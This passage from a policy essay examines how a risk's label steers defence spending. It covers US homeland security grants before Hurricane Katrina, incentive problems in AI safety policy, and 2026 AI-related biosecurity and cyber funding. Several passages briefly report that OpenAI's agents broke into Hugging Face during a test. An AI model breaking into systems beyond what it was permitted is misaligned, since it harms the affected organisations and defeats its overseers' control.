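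After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government gave far more money to first responders (police, fire, medical and public health workers). *Homeland Security* (2005), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined how the new Department of Homeland Security distributed this money. In four years, the department's agencies had awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments, mainly to prepare for terrorism. For the 2005 financial year, Congress put almost $2.4 billion into three programmes aimed explicitly at terrorism and about $960 million into programmes for all hazards. The two largest terrorism programmes had grown from about $130 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion.

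Responders need mostly the same capabilities whatever causes an emergency. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department had listed, including search and rescue, applied to natural disasters and accidents as well as attacks. Five of the other six, such as gathering intelligence, were for preventing attacks. The sixth was protecting critical infrastructure, which can also help in natural disasters, since shatterproof glass protects people from both bombs and storms.

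GAO interviewed state officials and 69 responder departments in ten states. Of the 39 departments that answered a question on the subject, 31 disagreed that federal training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. One official favoured equipment with everyday uses because it would not be left "rotting on the shelf". GAO did not choose the departments at random, so the numbers do not represent the whole country.

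GAO released its review on 11 August 2005. Eighteen days later, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast and flooded most of New Orleans. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) said that the auditors' interviews might have predicted the department's response.

The clearest example of a misdirected grant is in *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina. Terry Ebbert, New Orleans' director of homeland security, had asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods, but the request failed. Ebbert complained that the rules still tied most spending to weapons of mass destruction, although the Department of Homeland Security now claimed to prepare for all hazards.

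Officials who had run the grants disagreed. One said that a city could buy equipment for natural disasters if the equipment would also help it respond to a terrorist attack. Another pointed out that the 2004 grants had paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, including $925 million for communications systems that different emergency services could share. Much of the money labelled for terrorism therefore bought all-hazards defences. But such a rule doesn't count a purchase's other uses, just as the AI budget ignores 2 points of the repairs' benefit. As a result, boats for flood rescue qualify less easily than radios.

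GAO found that funding for all-hazards programmes grew alongside terrorism funding between 2001 and 2005, though more slowly. But grants to fire departments fell from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005. The proposed 2006 budget would have cut them to $500 million while continuing to put about three quarters of preparedness grants towards terrorism preparedness.

The emphasis on terrorism may have been reasonable. Money for prevention had to go mostly to terrorism, because good intelligence can stop an attack but nothing can stop a hurricane. Whether the government spent too much on terrorism depends on how likely another large attack was, which nobody knew. GAO also found it difficult to assess what the grants had achieved, because there were no comparable standards for responders' performance. *A Failure of Initiative* gives several other reasons for the poor response to Katrina,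 including the size of the storm and a shortage of experienced staff. We therefore have a documented case of a grant's label keeping a city from buying a useful defence, but no estimate of how many more people the boats would have saved.

After Hurricane Katrina, the Department of Homeland Security let states use its main grants to prepare for catastrophes in general, but only if the same activities also built capabilities related to terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* (2007) describes how Congress went further, reorganising the Federal Emergency Management Agency and giving it wider authority.

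### Shared benefits and concentrated costs

Shared defences may also be weak for a reason unrelated to blaming the wrong cause. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what happens when prevention fails. The policies specify when a company will test a model or hold it back, but include little about how AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together to an emergency.

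Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Many people benefit when a society can absorb a shock, but the burden falls on the few who slow down their work or pay for spare capacity. Suppose a shared emergency payment system would cost $5 million and save each of ten banks $1 million. Together the banks would gain $5 million after paying for it, but no bank would build it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which people stopped contributing to a common fund when they didn't know how much warming would set off a catastrophe.

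As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan saying what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might get access to public computing resources, and those that failed to act as promised could lose a deposit. Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to carry out.

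This argument is about incentives, not measured spending, and it holds even if the risk is attributed correctly. The ten banks could know exactly how much of their risk came from AI and still not build the shared system. A better estimate of AI's share would help if funders were confused about the causes, but it would not give anyone a reason to pay for a benefit that mostly goes to others. Getting them to pay takes a tax, a legal requirement or an agreement to share the cost.

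The same argument applies to safeguards on AI models. A developer that makes its model refuse to help attackers bears the cost, but hospitals, banks and power companies get most of the benefit. Mengesha's reasoning is therefore grounds to expect too little spending on both kinds of defence, though we can't tell from it which is more underfunded. Mengesha also says prevention should still come first for risks to humanity's existence.

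Neither Mengesha nor GAO measured how much money goes to the wrong defences because people attribute a risk to the wrong cause. The claim that this happens with AI is still an inference from the arithmetic and the history of the terrorism grants. Researchers could test part of this claim by giving officials the same description of a fragile network and the same list of remedies, but telling only half of them that some of the triggers involve AI. If that half spent less on repairs than the other half, the label would be responsible.

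### The cost of calling a risk old

The opposite mistake, which can be just as expensive, is to conclude that AI developers have little to pay for because the vulnerability existed before AI. Suppose a failure of the payment network would cost its users $1 billion. The AI trigger adds 0.92 percentage points to the yearly risk, so it costs them an average of $9.2 million a year. The safeguard would save them $7.4 million of that. If it costs the developer $2 million a year, it is worth having, but the developer would pay for it and receive none of the savings. Treating the network's fragility as the real problem leaves the users with the cost and gives the developer no reason to add the safeguard.

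Each side also has an interest in where the blame falls. A company that failed to install a patch would rather blame the AI model that exploited the flaw, and the model's developer would rather point to the missing patch.

Some safeguards can come only from developers. A water company can repair its own computers, but it cannot train somebody else's model to refuse an attacker's request or stop that developer from running a dangerous test on the open internet. One safeguard may also protect many systems at once. Suppose it costs $10 million and protects 100 networks like the one above, each of which would cost $1 million to repair. Spending $10 million on the safeguard would prevent about 0.74 disasters a year across the 100 networks. Spending it on repairs would fix ten of them and prevent about 0.25. The safeguard is now the better choice even though the AI trigger still has only a 2% chance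 a year. (Its advantage would shrink if attackers could switch to a model without it.)

Records of past disasters can also fail to show a new danger. If the chance of an AI trigger rises from 2% to 30% and an owner still assumes 2%, the owner will choose the repairs and forgo 2.1 points of risk reduction. That is more than the 1.7 points the manager of the AI budget gave up by choosing the safeguard when the chance was 2%, so it is not cautious to assume that AI adds no new danger.

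Older defences may not work against some AI risks. Bank capital and tested backups help society recover from a shock, but they would be of little use against an AI system capable of causing human extinction. If that danger is real, preventing it requires funding work on AI itself, and a rule that favoured all-hazards defences would underfund the only measures that could help.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, tries to avoid both mistakes by asking where the risk arises. Stout argues that people treat "AI" as a single thing to regulate, so any danger seems to justify broad oversight of whole systems, even though the problem in most of the worrying scenarios is that somebody can obtain and use a particular dangerous ability. Stout would therefore write clear rules against specific misuse, consider checking the identity of customers who want the most sensitive abilities,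 and spread defensive AI widely. Stout thinks licensed inspectors who assess entire models would slow the spread of defensive AI and depend on fees from the companies they inspect.

This is a good way to choose defences against criminals, and developers still have work to do, because only the company that provides a model can check who is using it. But Stout wrote in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The danger arose inside OpenAI, from its choice of test and its models' behaviour. Rules against misuse by customers would not have prevented it, so oversight of development needs funding too.

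### What alarm about AI pays for

Alarm about AI may also bring money to defences that work against other triggers, as concern about terrorism did when it led to funding for radios. The programmes below give some idea of whether this is happening with AI.

| Programme | Amount | Main reason given | Useful against other triggers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK national biosecurity centre, 2025 | £1 billion | Animal disease | Yes |
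| UK AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in credits and other help from AI companies | AI security | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120 million | AI security | Mostly no |
| UK Biosecurity Frontiers competition, 2026 | Up to £2 million | Biological risks | Yes |
| OpenAI's help for essential services, September 2026 | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | AI-enabled attacks | Yes |
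| OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, 2026 | Over $130 million | Risks from AI | Partly |
| Grant to Redwood Research, reported September 2026 | $36 million | AI safety | Mostly no |

The last column is a judgement about what each programme mainly supports. The British government promised £1 billion for a national biosecurity centre, and the case for it did not rest on AI. *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025) justified the centre by the poor state of the country's animal health laboratories and the growing risk of disease as the climate changes. The government later put £100 million into an AI biosecurity lab. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the lab will try to detect new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The lab received fifty times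 as much as the government offered in the competition that UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* announced for new ways to detect and respond to biological risks. Comparing only the lab and the competition would be misleading, because it would suggest that the AI label attracts the money.

The table has no rows for screening DNA orders, installing patches, detecting outbreaks or running public cyber agencies, so it cannot show whether AI safeguards get too large a share. Some of these costs are hard to find in any budget, because DNA companies pay for much of their own screening, software owners pay to install patches, and volunteers write many patches for free. Health and cyber agencies publish budgets, but their staff work on many threats at once, and it is hard to say how much of a patching team's time goes on AI.

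There is better evidence that fear of AI can support all-hazards defences. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* begins with the danger of people using AI to create biological weapons, but prioritises measures that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical treatments and earlier detection of outbreaks. All of these would help in an influenza pandemic that started on a farm. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Foundation launches 130M AI resilience push* puts the commitment at more than $130 million, though this also covers cyber security, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people.

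The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* likewise starts from AI and recommends both kinds of defence. It calls for independent audits of AI models, compulsory screening of DNA orders from private as well as government-funded buyers, and better monitoring of wastewater and air for signs of disease, including in rural areas. The monitoring would be useful even without AI. Other projects are narrower. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* describes a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI. That system would do little about a natural outbreak.

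In cyber security, OpenAI has promised $1 billion in help for organisations that protect essential services, through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme will start with American water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits. Many of these organisations have old security flaws that an ordinary criminal could exploit, so repairing them defends against human and AI intruders alike. The announcement came less than two months after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and without the alarm that followed, a small-town water company might well have waited longer for help.

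This funding is worth less than the totals suggest, partly because much of it isn't cash. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contributions to the British lab consist of model credits, model access and technical support. A laboratory can use credits to analyse samples but not to pay the people who collect them. OpenAI's help for essential services has the same problem. Defenders already find flaws faster than they can repair them, so subsidising the search will lengthen the queue unless enough of the $1 billion is spent on people who help with repairs. And if thousands of water companies and banks adopt the same AI security product, a fault in it could stop them all, as CrowdStrike's faulty update stopped work at many organisations in 2024.

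Second, new grants may replace government spending instead of adding to it. Almeida (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*, notes that the foundation promised to give $1 billion in a year, compared with $7.6 million in 2024, while the US government was cutting or freezing research funding. If a foundation gives $60 million for detecting outbreaks and the government then cuts its spending on the same work by $50 million, total funding rises by only $10 million. To know how much money alarm about AI has added, we would need to know what the government would have spent without the grants.

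Third, some of the money depends on how well AI companies do. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Only part of that would go to reducing risk, and it could shrink quickly if AI share prices fell. Such a fall would also hurt lenders and investors, so donors might have less to give just when a financial crisis made governments less able to replace their funding.

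Better measurement would cost little by comparison. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced a grant in October 2026 to find out whether AI models' scores on biology tests reflect what people can do with the models in a real laboratory. Funders could move money from model safeguards to outbreak detection if high scores turn out to be poor predictors of laboratory success. If the scores are good predictors, the case for the safeguards would be stronger, and AI companies would find it harder to argue that their models add nothing new.
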